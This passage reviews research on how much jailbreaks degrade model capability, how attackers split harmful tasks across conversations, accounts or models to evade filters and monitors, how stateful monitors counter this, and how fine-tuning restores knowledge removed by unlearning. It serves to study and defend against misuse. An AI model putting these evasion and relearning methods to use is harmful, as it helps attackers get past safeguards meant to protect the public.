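| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when jailbroken | Absolute loss, in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
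| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

An attacker cares about the third column more than the last two. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was more accurate than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak, and almost as accurate as Opus 4.5. At that point, an average jailbreak lowers accuracy by about one model generation, and the attacker can recover that loss with the next release.

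The distinction matters most on CloningScenarios. There, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%, a loss of 23.8 percentage points, while Haiku 4.5 lost 17.9. Relative to normal accuracy, however, Haiku lost more (31.1%, compared with 24.5% for Opus). Someone who jailbroke Opus would still get 73.2% of the answers right, compared with 39.7% from Haiku. Extra thinking increased the relative loss of Opus 4.6 on this benchmark from 17.3% to 24.5%, because normal accuracy rose faster than jailbroken accuracy. A developer who watched only the jailbreak tax would conclude that extra thinking had made the model safer, even though it gives an attacker more correct answers.

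CloningScenarios accounts for most of the 7.7% average loss. On the other four benchmarks, the relative loss of Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking was 0%, 2.3%, 5.5% and 6.3%. CloningScenarios appears to contain only 33 questions, since every normal score is a multiple of 1/33, so its results are less certain than the rest.

The trend is steeper after correcting for guessing. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Measured from that baseline, Haiku 4.5 lost about 64% of its ability, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 8%.

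Zhu and colleagues attribute much of the trend to how the jailbreaks work. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the question, so the model has to recover it before answering. In transcripts from three of the models, success at recovering the text was strongly correlated with accuracy, and Opus 4.5 could read several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Most of the other jailbreaks, which leave the question readable, caused single-digit losses on every model above Haiku. Longer jailbreaks also tended to cause larger losses. The number of tokens added to the question had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the relative loss, where 1 means that the two always rise together.

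### Why an earlier study found no such trend

Nikolić and colleagues had asked the same question and reached the opposite answer. They tested three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and for most attacks the tax was about as high on the largest model as on the smallest.

The choice of attacks probably explains much of the disagreement. The jailbreaks that reduced ability most in their study had another model rewrite the request. If the rewrite drops a number or confuses the question, the target model can't recover the lost information, however capable it is. Some versions of the attack instructed the rewriting model to leave the core of the question alone, but it may not always have done so. The 28 jailbreaks in the Anthropic study use fixed templates instead of a second model. They make a question harder to read, but a capable enough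 model can still recover it.

The models also differ, since the Llama models date from 2024 and lacked the extended thinking that helped Opus 4.6. Both results can therefore be right. Better models avoid the losses caused by a difficult disguise, but they can't repair a question that the attack has damaged. An attacker who knows this will choose jailbreaks that leave the question intact.

### Reasoning, recall and longer tasks

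Jailbreaks may impair reasoning more than recall. To estimate how much reasoning each benchmark requires, Zhu and colleagues tested the models without jailbreaks, comparing their accuracy when they answered immediately with their accuracy under the best of the other prompting methods. Reasoning added about 1 point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall, and about 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks caused a relative loss of 12.0% on WMDP and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

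The link between how much reasoning helps on a benchmark and how much performance a jailbreak costs is less regular across all five benchmarks. CloningScenarios had the largest average loss, about 25%, although reasoning helped less there than on GPQA Diamond. Its questions contain long procedures, and disguising them adds a lot of text. The typical jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question, compared with about 1,300 to 2,200 for questions from the other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues call the link with reasoning suggestive, because they tested only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

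Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between the difficulty of a math problem and how much accuracy a jailbreak removes. The most damaging jailbreak they tested removed more than 80% of the accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but it removed at least as much on grade-school problems.

Small losses could still matter to someone who needs many correct answers in a row. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored 92.4% on GPQA normally and 87.3% when jailbroken. At those rates, the chance of getting ten answers right in a row would fall from about 45% (0.924¹⁰) to about 26% (0.873¹⁰). A relative loss of 5.5% per answer would become a relative loss of 43% for a project that needs all ten. Sharma and colleagues use a similar multi-step model to argue that their classifiers greatly reduce the risk.

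The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the attacker never notices one. Someone who can test each step before moving on would lose much less. The calculation is therefore stronger evidence that the tax hinders beginners than that it hinders anyone with training or a laboratory.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on longer tasks. A version of Opus 4.6 without safety training acted as a research agent, searching for information, using tools and passing parts of the work to other agents. Its average score over 30 biology tasks was 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced this by 40.0% in relative terms, to about 35%, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak.

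The 40% loss is far more than the 11.4% that Opus 4.6 lost on the multiple-choice questions, but nobody had designed these jailbreaks for agents. When the researchers first tried the disguises, the agent recovered the task from the disguise once and then did all its work in plain language, which a monitor could easily have caught. They then told the agent to keep its work disguised throughout, but it did so in only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the disguise. Accuracy might have fallen further if the agent had disguised every turn, and might have fallen less if an attacker had taken time to adapt a jailbreak. Because the 40% figure comes from nine hastily adapted attacks on one agent, a developer can't treat it as the least that an attacker would lose.

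### An attacker does not use the average jailbreak

Most of the 28 jailbreaks included in the average loss do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so their effect on the model's accuracy hardly matters. To find out which ones do get past, Zhu and colleagues tried each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests to the three models that the classifiers protect: Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

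The strongest attack got 92% to 100% of these requests past the classifiers and reduced the models' accuracy by less than 5%. The next strongest got 84% past on two of the three models, while lowering accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some elaborate disguises got 52% to 92% past but reduced accuracy by about a third. The classifiers nearly always blocked the remaining jailbreaks, whether or not those jailbreaks made the model's answers worse.

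Attackers who can only use elaborate disguises get a noticeably less capable model, while those who have the strongest attack lose almost none of the model's ability.

However, the researchers measured evasion on 25 harmful requests and accuracy on harmless benchmarks, and they assumed that the loss of ability is the same for both. The loss might be larger on harmful requests, because safety training could make a model vague or evasive about them even after it stops refusing. Benchmark questions wouldn't reveal this. A similar problem appeared in the watermark experiments of Huang and colleagues, where the rewrites that evaded the detector were often not the ones that kept the meaning. To rule it out for jailbreaks, a tester would have to grade the particular harmful answers that got past the classifiers, as the rubric tests do.

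All the models in the study are Anthropic's, and Anthropic also ran the tests. It had little reason to exaggerate this result, which weakens an argument it could otherwise use in favor of its own models.

Zhu and colleagues advise that safety cases, the structured arguments developers make to show that a model is safe enough to release, should not rely on jailbreaks making a frontier model much less capable. A developer that wants to assume some loss when estimating risk should first measure it for the specific model, jailbreak and task. This seems right, because in the agent test the same model kept nearly all of its score under one jailbreak and lost three quarters of it under another.

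### Results on later models

More recent evidence from another company is similar. *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an account of OpenAI's published tests by the security firm Penligent, reports that OpenAI tested the strongest universal jailbreak that its automated search had found on CyberGym, a set of long cybersecurity tasks that can involve hundreds of tool uses. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.6% of the tasks normally and 83.0% when jailbroken, an absolute loss of 0.6 points and a relative loss of about 0.7%.

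This result covers one attack in one field, but the tasks are long, and the loss is far smaller than the 40% that Zhu and colleagues found for agents. OpenAI had spent more than 700,000 hours of specialized-chip time searching for jailbreaks that work across many requests. The smaller loss fits the suspicion that poorly adapted attacks caused the earlier losses, although the two tests also differ in subject and model.

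Despite the 83.0% figure, the attack usually failed against the product. With OpenAI's safeguards switched on, the same jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added protection against this particular attack. The safeguards worked by blocking the jailbreak, so if they had missed it, the attacker would have had nearly the model's full ability.

The UK government's AI Security Institute also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before its release. Penligent reports that these appeared not to reduce the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. The testers had help that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the rules the safeguards enforce. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that the institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the previous model, GPT-5.5. Within hours, the institute also had a jailbreak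 for single questions to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and it extended this to agents within days.

Other attackers may find it much harder to jailbreak a model. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of a reliable jailbreak by attacking four leading models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for far less, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure models. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long tasks.

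These results concern how hard it is to find a jailbreak, which developers can apparently still make harder. The jailbreak tax is instead how much worse a model's answers get once it is jailbroken. On the strongest models with published measurements, the best attacks have brought this tax close to zero.

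## Can useful results be assembled from answers that pass the filter?

A filter can block a harmful answer only if the answer appears in readable form. The safeguards in the previous section also depend on the valuable text appearing in one conversation, where a classifier can catch it. An attacker can instead ask for the text in encoded form, or ask for several harmless pieces and combine them elsewhere. In the second case, each response may score near zero on the quality function Q as an answer to the forbidden prompt, while the combination scores near one.

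### Text that only the user can read

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that forbid text because of its meaning, for instance because it gives instructions for tax fraud. It argues that a filter that forbids a text should also forbid an encrypted copy sent to someone who has the key, since that person can recover the original. More generally, if y is forbidden and g is a reversible transformation, then g(y) is forbidden for any user who can undo g.

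This rule leads to an impossibility theorem. If the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and the filter has no information about which ones the user can undo, then the filter must permit either all texts up to a fixed maximum length or none of them.

Suppose a filter permits a certain weather report and forbids a certain recipe for fraud. One reversible transformation swaps these two texts and leaves all others unchanged. When the model outputs the weather report, it might be the transformed fraud recipe, and a user who knows the swap could recover the recipe. The filter must then forbid the weather report too. The same argument applies to every other permitted text, so the filter has to forbid everything or nothing.

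The theorem assumes the model can carry out the transformation accurately. Glukhov and colleagues noted that models in 2023 often made mistakes at this, but expected that tools for running code would help. The assumption has become more realistic since then, because newer models lose much less accuracy when a jailbreak disguises the text.

The swap itself is less realistic, because an attacker would already have to know the fraud recipe to set it up. Someone who doesn't know it needs a code that works on any text. The output of a simple code looks like gibberish, which a provider can block, although this also affects people with ordinary reasons to ask for encoded data.

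The theorem therefore means that no filter that checks only the output can always be right. It doesn't establish how often a filter will fail or how much work the attacker must do. Glukhov and colleagues also say that it doesn't cover filters that examine requests and answers together, as some of Anthropic's classifiers now do.

In their most extreme example, a filter permits only two outputs, "yes" and "no". A user could still extract a forbidden text one bit at a time, in separate conversations. But a text of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 24,000 requests, and the model would have to compose exactly the same text every time. A limit on requests per account would probably stop this attack.

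### Harmless questions with a forbidden answer

The same paper describes mosaic prompting, a method that needs no code. The user asks for permitted parts in separate conversations and then combines them, which requires knowing how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, where the parts are single letters, the user could build any text but would have to know it already.

In an invented example, a school's chatbot knows which of eight finalists has won a prize and must not reveal the name. A student asks which finalists have an appointment with the photographer, which have families in the front row, and which have names that fit on the trophy. Each answer lists four finalists. Only two are on both of the first two lists, and only one is on all three. If the student knows that the winner will be on every list, the student can work out the name from the three answers. A filter that checks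 each answer separately would pass them all, because no single answer identifies the winner.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call this kind of questioner an inferential adversary. They measure success by how much the attacker learns, whether or not the model ever produces a forbidden text. If p₀ is the probability the attacker gives to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ the probability afterward, the leak is

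p₁ × log(p₁/p₀)

The factor p₁ gives more weight to attackers who end up fairly sure. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

The student initially assigns the winner a probability of 1/8. The first answer leaks 0.25 bits, the first two together leak 1 bit, and all three leak 3 bits. The last answer accounts for two thirds of the total, although on its own it reveals no more than the first.

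### A guarantee and its cost to ordinary users

Glukhov and colleagues define a guarantee against such attackers. A defense meets it if the expected leak over k exchanges is at most ε, for any questions the attacker asks and any prior beliefs in a specified set. If the answers depend on each other only through the secret, the provider can meet the guarantee by limiting the leak from each exchange to ε/k.

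The word "expected" matters because the proof averages over all the answers the attacker thinks the model might give, many of which would rule out the real winner. On this average, the three questions in the puzzle leak only 3/8 in total, so a provider could satisfy a limit of 3/8 and still let the student find out the winner's name.

One defense that meets the guarantee is to withhold answers at random. The provider returns the model's real answer with probability

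t = min(ε/L, 1)

and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as a blank reply. L is the largest expected leak that any single question could cause without the defense. Ordinary users then get only a fraction t of the model's usual value. If the worst question could leak ten times the limit, nine replies in ten are blank. If the same limit has to cover ten questions, each gets a tenth of it, and 99 replies in 100 are blank.

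A better defense could reduce the harm to some users, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit on how useful any defense that meets the guarantee can be. The limit is tightest for people whose questions overlap with the forbidden one. Under a rule against bioweapons, a virology student could get much less useful answers, while someone asking about cooking need not be affected. The guarantee is better for describing this trade-off than for building a filter, because a provider would have to know the worst possible question and what attackers already believe to apply it.

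The paper also tests the attack. A small model split each forbidden question into six smaller ones, sent them to Llama 3.1 70B through filters on both requests and answers, and used the replies to choose among the multiple-choice options. In three of four comparisons, splitting leaked slightly more than twice as much information as PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the question. In the fourth, the difference could easily have been chance. Splitting also set off the filters less often. The test used only 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, and picking the right option is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

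### Dividing the work between models

Some pieces of a harmful task are harmful by themselves, and a well-protected model will refuse them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that these pieces are often easy. An attacker can give the hard, harmless work to a strong model and the easy, harmful work to a weak model that doesn't refuse.

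In one test, the goal was working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded about 43% of the time, but neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The weaker model's ability also matters, since Claude 3 Opus succeeded only 4% of the time when paired with the smaller Llama 2 13B. GPT-4 judged the code, and no security experts checked the results.

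Strong models have improved greatly since then, but the pieces of a harmful task are still hard to recognize. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split harmful tasks for AI agents into steps and showed each step separately to three safety classifiers. The classifiers judged about 97% of the steps harmless, and agents refused the steps far less often than they refused the whole tasks.

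The attacker can also use a protected model's harmless answers as training data. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, trained open models on answers to harmless chemistry questions. This closed a substantial part, but less than half, of the gap between an open model and an unrestricted frontier model on harmful tasks. Training directly on harmful answers worked better, so the safeguards still reduced what the attacker could gain.

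### What splitting costs the attacker

Splitting a task takes skill and may make the result less useful. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured this with 50 biosecurity questions that weak models usually got wrong and protected models tended to refuse. The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models they tested.

| Model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
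|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting a question into smaller ones helped most with GPT-5, which was the hardest to jailbreak, but about half of the answers were still wrong. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the smaller questions, so many of them must still have looked suspicious. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most questions anyway, an ordinary jailbreak worked better than splitting. When Brown and colleagues split harmless questions that GPT-4.1 would answer directly, accuracy fell. An attacker therefore has a reason to split a task only when the model refuses to do it whole.

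How an attacker splits a task can matter more than whether they split it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) had a weaker model direct GPT-5.2 through 12 hacking exercises, three times each. Working alone, the weaker model solved none of them and GPT-5.2 solved 44%. Together, they succeeded in 42% of attempts when the weaker model passed on the whole task, 28% when it followed a fixed plan for splitting the task, and 64% when it chose each request after seeing the previous answer.

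The parts also have to work when combined. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) split 491 forbidden programming tasks into two to six parts each. About 86% of the individual parts worked, but only 262 tasks, or 53%, worked when reassembled. With an average of 4.4 parts per task, that is close to the rate expected if the parts failed independently. They requested each part only once, so an attacker who tested the code and asked again would do better.

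Errors in the assembled result can be much harder to find outside programming. Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in chemistry answers, and a rubric that counts expected technical terms missed most of the mistakes, including some that would ruin the procedure. Such a rubric may overstate how useful the result remains after a task is split into separate questions.

### Defenses with memory

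A provider can look for requests that are harmful in combination by keeping a record of earlier ones. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues kept a list of each user's most suspicious requests and had a language model review it. This raised the detector's AUC, the chance that it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, from 0.71 to 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing. An attacker could still weaken the defense by mixing in many harmless requests, and it works only if the provider can trace all the requests to one user.

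Monitors may also detect an attack too late to stop it, for example after an agent has sent stolen data. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) found in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that monitors with the whole conversation detected split attacks well (AUC 0.95) but were poor at identifying the point where the conversation became harmful.

Attackers have already spread their work across conversations. In a case Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about thirty targets. They used an outside program to divide the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the attack by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

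In their 2026 study, Brown and colleagues automate that kind of search with a monitor that groups similar requests from all accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks while refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor without memory caught 55% at the same rate of false alarms. The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem.

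Sun and colleagues ask what the best possible defender could do if attackers use accounts that nobody can link. Their ideal defender has unlimited computing power, sees every request, and knows exactly which piece of which forbidden task each request would supply. It knows everything except who will combine the answers. Three requests from one attacker's three accounts look just like requests from three strangers who each need one piece for ordinary work.

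Since the attacker needs every piece, the defender can stop the attack by withholding one. The cheapest choice is the piece that the fewest other people want, but the defender must refuse those people too. Suppose a task has three pieces, which 10, 20 and 50 harmless users also request. Stopping the attack every time means refusing 10 harmless requests, and stopping it half the time means refusing five on average. If attackers get one try per piece, the lowest success rate any defender can force on them is

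max(0, 1 − B/D)

where B is the expected number of harmless requests refused, and D adds up, over all protected tasks, the number of harmless requests for each task's least popular piece.

Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces an attacker would need to complete 91 tasks. Stopping every attack would require refusing 1,998 of these harmless requests, or 17.54%. A defender willing to refuse 1% of them could stop only about 6% of attacks.

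These figures assume that harmless users arrive through new accounts. If they instead use long-standing accounts that the provider recognizes, it can be stricter with newcomers and stop every attack while refusing only about 0.80% of harmless requests. Memory is very useful in this case, but the advantage disappears when attackers can try again. With a 1% limit on false refusals, attacks succeed 37% of the time with two tries per piece and 92% with sixteen. Part of this increase depends on how the provider counts false refusals, because harmless users retry too and every refusal counts against the limit. If the provider counts only harmless users who never get an answer, extra tries make no difference to the formula. But attackers can also learn from refusals which wordings and accounts get through, while the provider never learns whether a refusal stopped an attack.

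Sun and colleagues also tested practical defenses, including a version of Brown and colleagues' grouping monitor. Within the permitted rate of false refusals, it stopped no attacks in the main one-try test. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among ordinary coding and web tasks, where related pieces stand out. Sun and colleagues added many harmless users who wanted the same pieces, and gave the monitor a much smaller judging model. Public data doesn't show which situation is closer to a real provider's traffic.

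The proof doesn't cover defenses that obtain new information or make attempts expensive. A provider could verify identities, charge for new accounts, limit requests from accounts without a good record, or let sensitive code run only in an environment it controls. These measures reduce privacy or access for ordinary users, but they also make attacks more expensive. For example, if new accounts carry a fee, someone who uses one for every piece and every retry has to pay for each account.

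## Does restoring removed knowledge cost the attacker the rest of the model?

Limits on accounts and requests work only while a model runs on its provider's computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy without filters and train it further, and the developer can't recall the copies. To publish the weights but withhold knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon, a developer has to remove that knowledge from the model.

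An attacker can restore removed knowledge by fine-tuning the model, which is called a relearning attack. Fine-tuning on one subject can make a model worse at others, but researchers who measured the damage from light fine-tuning found almost none. Developers therefore can't rely on the attacker's need for a useful model to prevent relearning, and recent work tries to make relearning harder.

### How researchers score unlearning

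The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set covers the subject to remove, and the retain set represents what the model should keep, such as general biology or ordinary Wikipedia articles. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of two penalties, which Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write in the form

L = α_f·L_f + α_r·L_r

L_f is high while the model still handles the forget set normally, and L_r is high if its behavior on the retain set changes. The two α values set the balance between forgetting and preserving the model's other behavior.

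Researchers then give the model two multiple-choice tests, on which guessing scores 25%. WMDP, which Zhu and colleagues also used for jailbreaks, covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons. MMLU covers 57 subjects and measures retained utility, or how well the model still does on ordinary tasks. In one of Dang and colleagues' experiments, unlearning trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to push its internal activations in a fixed random direction whenever it processed hazardous text. Its accuracy fell from 54.4% to 25.6% on WMDP and from 58.4% to 55.9% on MMLU. By these scores the removal looks nearly perfect, since WMDP accuracy dropped almost to the guessing rate while MMLU accuracy dropped by only 2.5 points.

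A developer could also get 25% on WMDP by ruining the whole model, so a low WMDP score means little without a score for general ability. Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried to recover knowledge from eight kinds of unlearned model by rewording the questions in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. Seven kinds held up, but four of them had lost accuracy on a short version of MMLU, and Jang and colleagues suspect that part of the robustness of those four was general weakness. The eighth, ELM, had kept its general ability. When the researchers put Hindi filler text in front of each biology question, ELM's accuracy rose from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model.

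### The attacker's two numbers

A relearning attack needs the same pair of scores. Let H₀ be the original model's accuracy on hazardous questions, H₁ its accuracy after unlearning and H₂ its accuracy after the attack. Let G₁ and G₂ be general accuracy before and after the attack. The fraction of the removed ability that the attacker recovers is

R = (H₂ − H₁) / (H₀ − H₁)

and the share of general accuracy that the attacker keeps is

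K = G₂ / G₁

The attacker wants both R and K to be close to 1. A developer who relies on the attacker's need for a useful model assumes that K will fall well below 1 before R gets close to 1.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, restored most of a model's removed knowledge with little loss of general ability. They attacked a version of Zephyr-7B that had been trained with RMU, the best-known random-direction method. RMU had cut accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on ten passages from the retain set raised it to 61.6%, so R was 92%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than two points. The retain set excludes hazardous material by design, so the ten passages are very unlikely to have taught the model the answers, a possibility that *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*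 raises.

Five passages from the forget set worked slightly better, restoring 94% of the removed ability and raising MMLU accuracy from 57.1% to 58.0%, nearly the original 58.1%. K was slightly above 1 because the attack also repaired some of the damage from unlearning.

Recovery was so fast because the knowledge was still in the model. Łucki and colleagues also restored the RMU model to 64.7% without any training, by removing certain directions from its activations as it ran. The same technique reduced general ability in a model unlearned with NPO, which trains a model to make hazardous answers less likely. R was only 45%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 52.1% to 45.6%, which makes K about 0.88. But an attacker would have no reason to use the technique on that model, since fine-tuning it on ten retain-set passages recovered 66% of the ability and lowered MMLU accuracy by less than two points.

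Both numbers come from multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass without being very useful. Łucki and colleagues counted the most probable of the letters A to D as the model's answer, even if it would have written something else. An RMU model writes gibberish when it detects a hazardous subject. Putting an optimized string of text before the question raised its accuracy to 53.9%, but the strings that scored best didn't always restore its ability to hold a conversation. Other strings restored that ability, but the model's answers were confident and often wrong. Someone who wants written instructions could therefore gain less than R suggests, and a grader would have to read the answers to find out how much less.

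### Slower recovery in newer methods

Unlearning methods have improved since 2024. Das and Roy (2026) present one called LOCUS in *Where, What, and How to Forget*. It looks for the parts of the network that contribute most to hazardous answers and changes only those, in the directions that ordinary tasks use least. They compared it with gradient ascent, which adjusts the whole model to predict the forget set worse. To attack each model, they fine-tuned it on 100 examples of hazardous biology for up to 100 steps, each a single update to the weights.

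The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions for Qwen3-8B, an open model that originally scored 64.8%. The formula for R gives the recovered fractions.

| Fine-tuning steps | Gradient ascent: accuracy | Gradient ascent: recovered | LOCUS: accuracy | LOCUS: recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.9% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 52% | 40.1% | 9% |
| 25 | 61.0% | 85% | 44.5% | 25% |
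| 50 | 63.8% | 96% | 51.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 64.5% | 99% | 58.4% | 76% |

With LOCUS, the attacker needs about five times as many steps to recover half of the ability. That is an improvement, but 50 steps on 100 examples is still very little work, and accuracy was rising when the test ended. Das and Roy describe the result as delay rather than permanent deletion.

They report only hazardous accuracy for this attack, so we can calculate R but not K. Unlearning had already lowered MMLU accuracy from 67.4% to 56.8% with gradient ascent and to 64.9% with LOCUS. An attacker who restored 99% of the hazardous knowledge might still have the weaker gradient ascent model, or the fine-tuning might have repaired the damage, as it partly did for Łucki and colleagues. A developer would need K to argue that relearning spoils the model.

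Even a low K might not deter every attacker. Weights are easy to copy, so an attacker can use a damaged copy for hazardous questions and an untouched copy for everything else. The damage then matters only for tasks that need both the restored knowledge and the damaged abilities.

### Why the cost of recovery became the measure

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys unlearning research up to mid-2026. None of the methods it reviews achieves the original aim of true forgetting, where the model matches one that never saw the material.

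Even if a model truly forgot a subject, anyone with the weights, suitable text and enough computing power could eventually teach it again, because a model can learn a subject it has never seen. This is true whichever defense a developer chooses, so the useful comparison between defenses is what an attacker must use or give up to restore the knowledge.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define that cost for a given attack as a recovery time:

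τ = the smallest number of updates after which the model's average error on the attack data is at most ε

where ε is the error the attacker is willing to accept. If the attack never gets there, τ is infinite. They add that one can restrict the definition to attacks that stay within a fixed loss of general ability. This restriction is the assumption of a value-preserving adversary in another form. It can only lengthen the recovery time, since it rules out attacks that restore the knowledge by wrecking everything else.

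Besides running the training updates, an attacker has to find the text, rent the hardware and know how to use both. A natural baseline for this effort is what it would take to teach the subject to a model that never saw it. Restoring the knowledge to most unlearned models takes far less.

### Never teaching the material

Developers can remove the material from the training data before training starts, so that the model is never trained on it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this for biology that could help with weapons. The filter that needs the least computing power discards any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the main training documents. A less strict version sends those documents to a small classifier and keeps the ones classified as harmless. Running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

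The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered or unfiltered data. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the hazardous subject but performed no worse on unrelated tests. They then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as unfiltered models protected after training. Earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

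O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. Das and Roy report ordinary WMDP accuracy, so a model that regained only test-taking tricks could appear to have recovered some knowledge. This makes the middle rows of their table hard to interpret, though a score of 61% or more is well above what choosing the longest answer would achieve.

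Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles restored none of the removed knowledge in a filtered model, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's processing of hazardous text. So even an ordinary customer that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could remove a fragile safeguard by accident.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by also training models on biology papers altered to include false information. They hoped false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. They found no convincing improvement over filtering, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

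### Suppressing knowledge during training

Filters miss some documents, and a model can learn parts of a subject from text on related subjects. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) therefore uses some of the discarded documents as negative examples. Training runs as usual on the filtered data, but every 50 steps are followed by one step of gradient ascent on discarded text, which makes the model worse at predicting that text. Ordinary training continues throughout, so it can repair accidental damage to other subjects as it happens.

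Glarou and Jaggi used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject, and biology as the neighboring subject to protect. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text, and trained models with between 113 million and about 1 billion parameters on the rest. The attacker then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. Recovery was complete when the model predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered text. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached complete recovery soonest.

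The table shows the results for the largest models. Test loss rises as the model assigns lower probability to the correct answers, so an increase is bad for subjects the developer wants to keep. All changes are relative to the unfiltered model, before the attack.

| Defense | PubMed tokens needed to recover | Change in medical test loss | Change in biology test loss | Change in general test loss |
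|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Filtering single words and word parts | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Restoring the removed knowledge took 20.36 times as many fine-tuning tokens with DETER as with filtering alone. DETER also lowered the model's scores by another 0.13 on general tests and 0.15 on biology. These drops seem modest, and DETER harmed biology performance less than two of the alternatives did. On general text rather than test questions, its loss was only 0.01 above the unfiltered model's.

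The medical column shows that the usual measure of unlearning, the model's score before an attack, is a poor guide to how long the attack will take. The model scored worst on medicine after RMU, yet the attacker restored that knowledge with less than a tenth of the text that DETER required. In smaller experiments, a variant of DETER produced a very large medical loss that nearly vanished within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

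The advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times at 113 million parameters to 4, 14 and 20 times at the larger sizes. The suppression setting was weaker for the largest model, so the 14 and 20 times figures aren't fully comparable. Nobody has shown that the trend continues at the size of current frontier models, or for a subject that is actually dangerous. Glarou and Jaggi state both limits.

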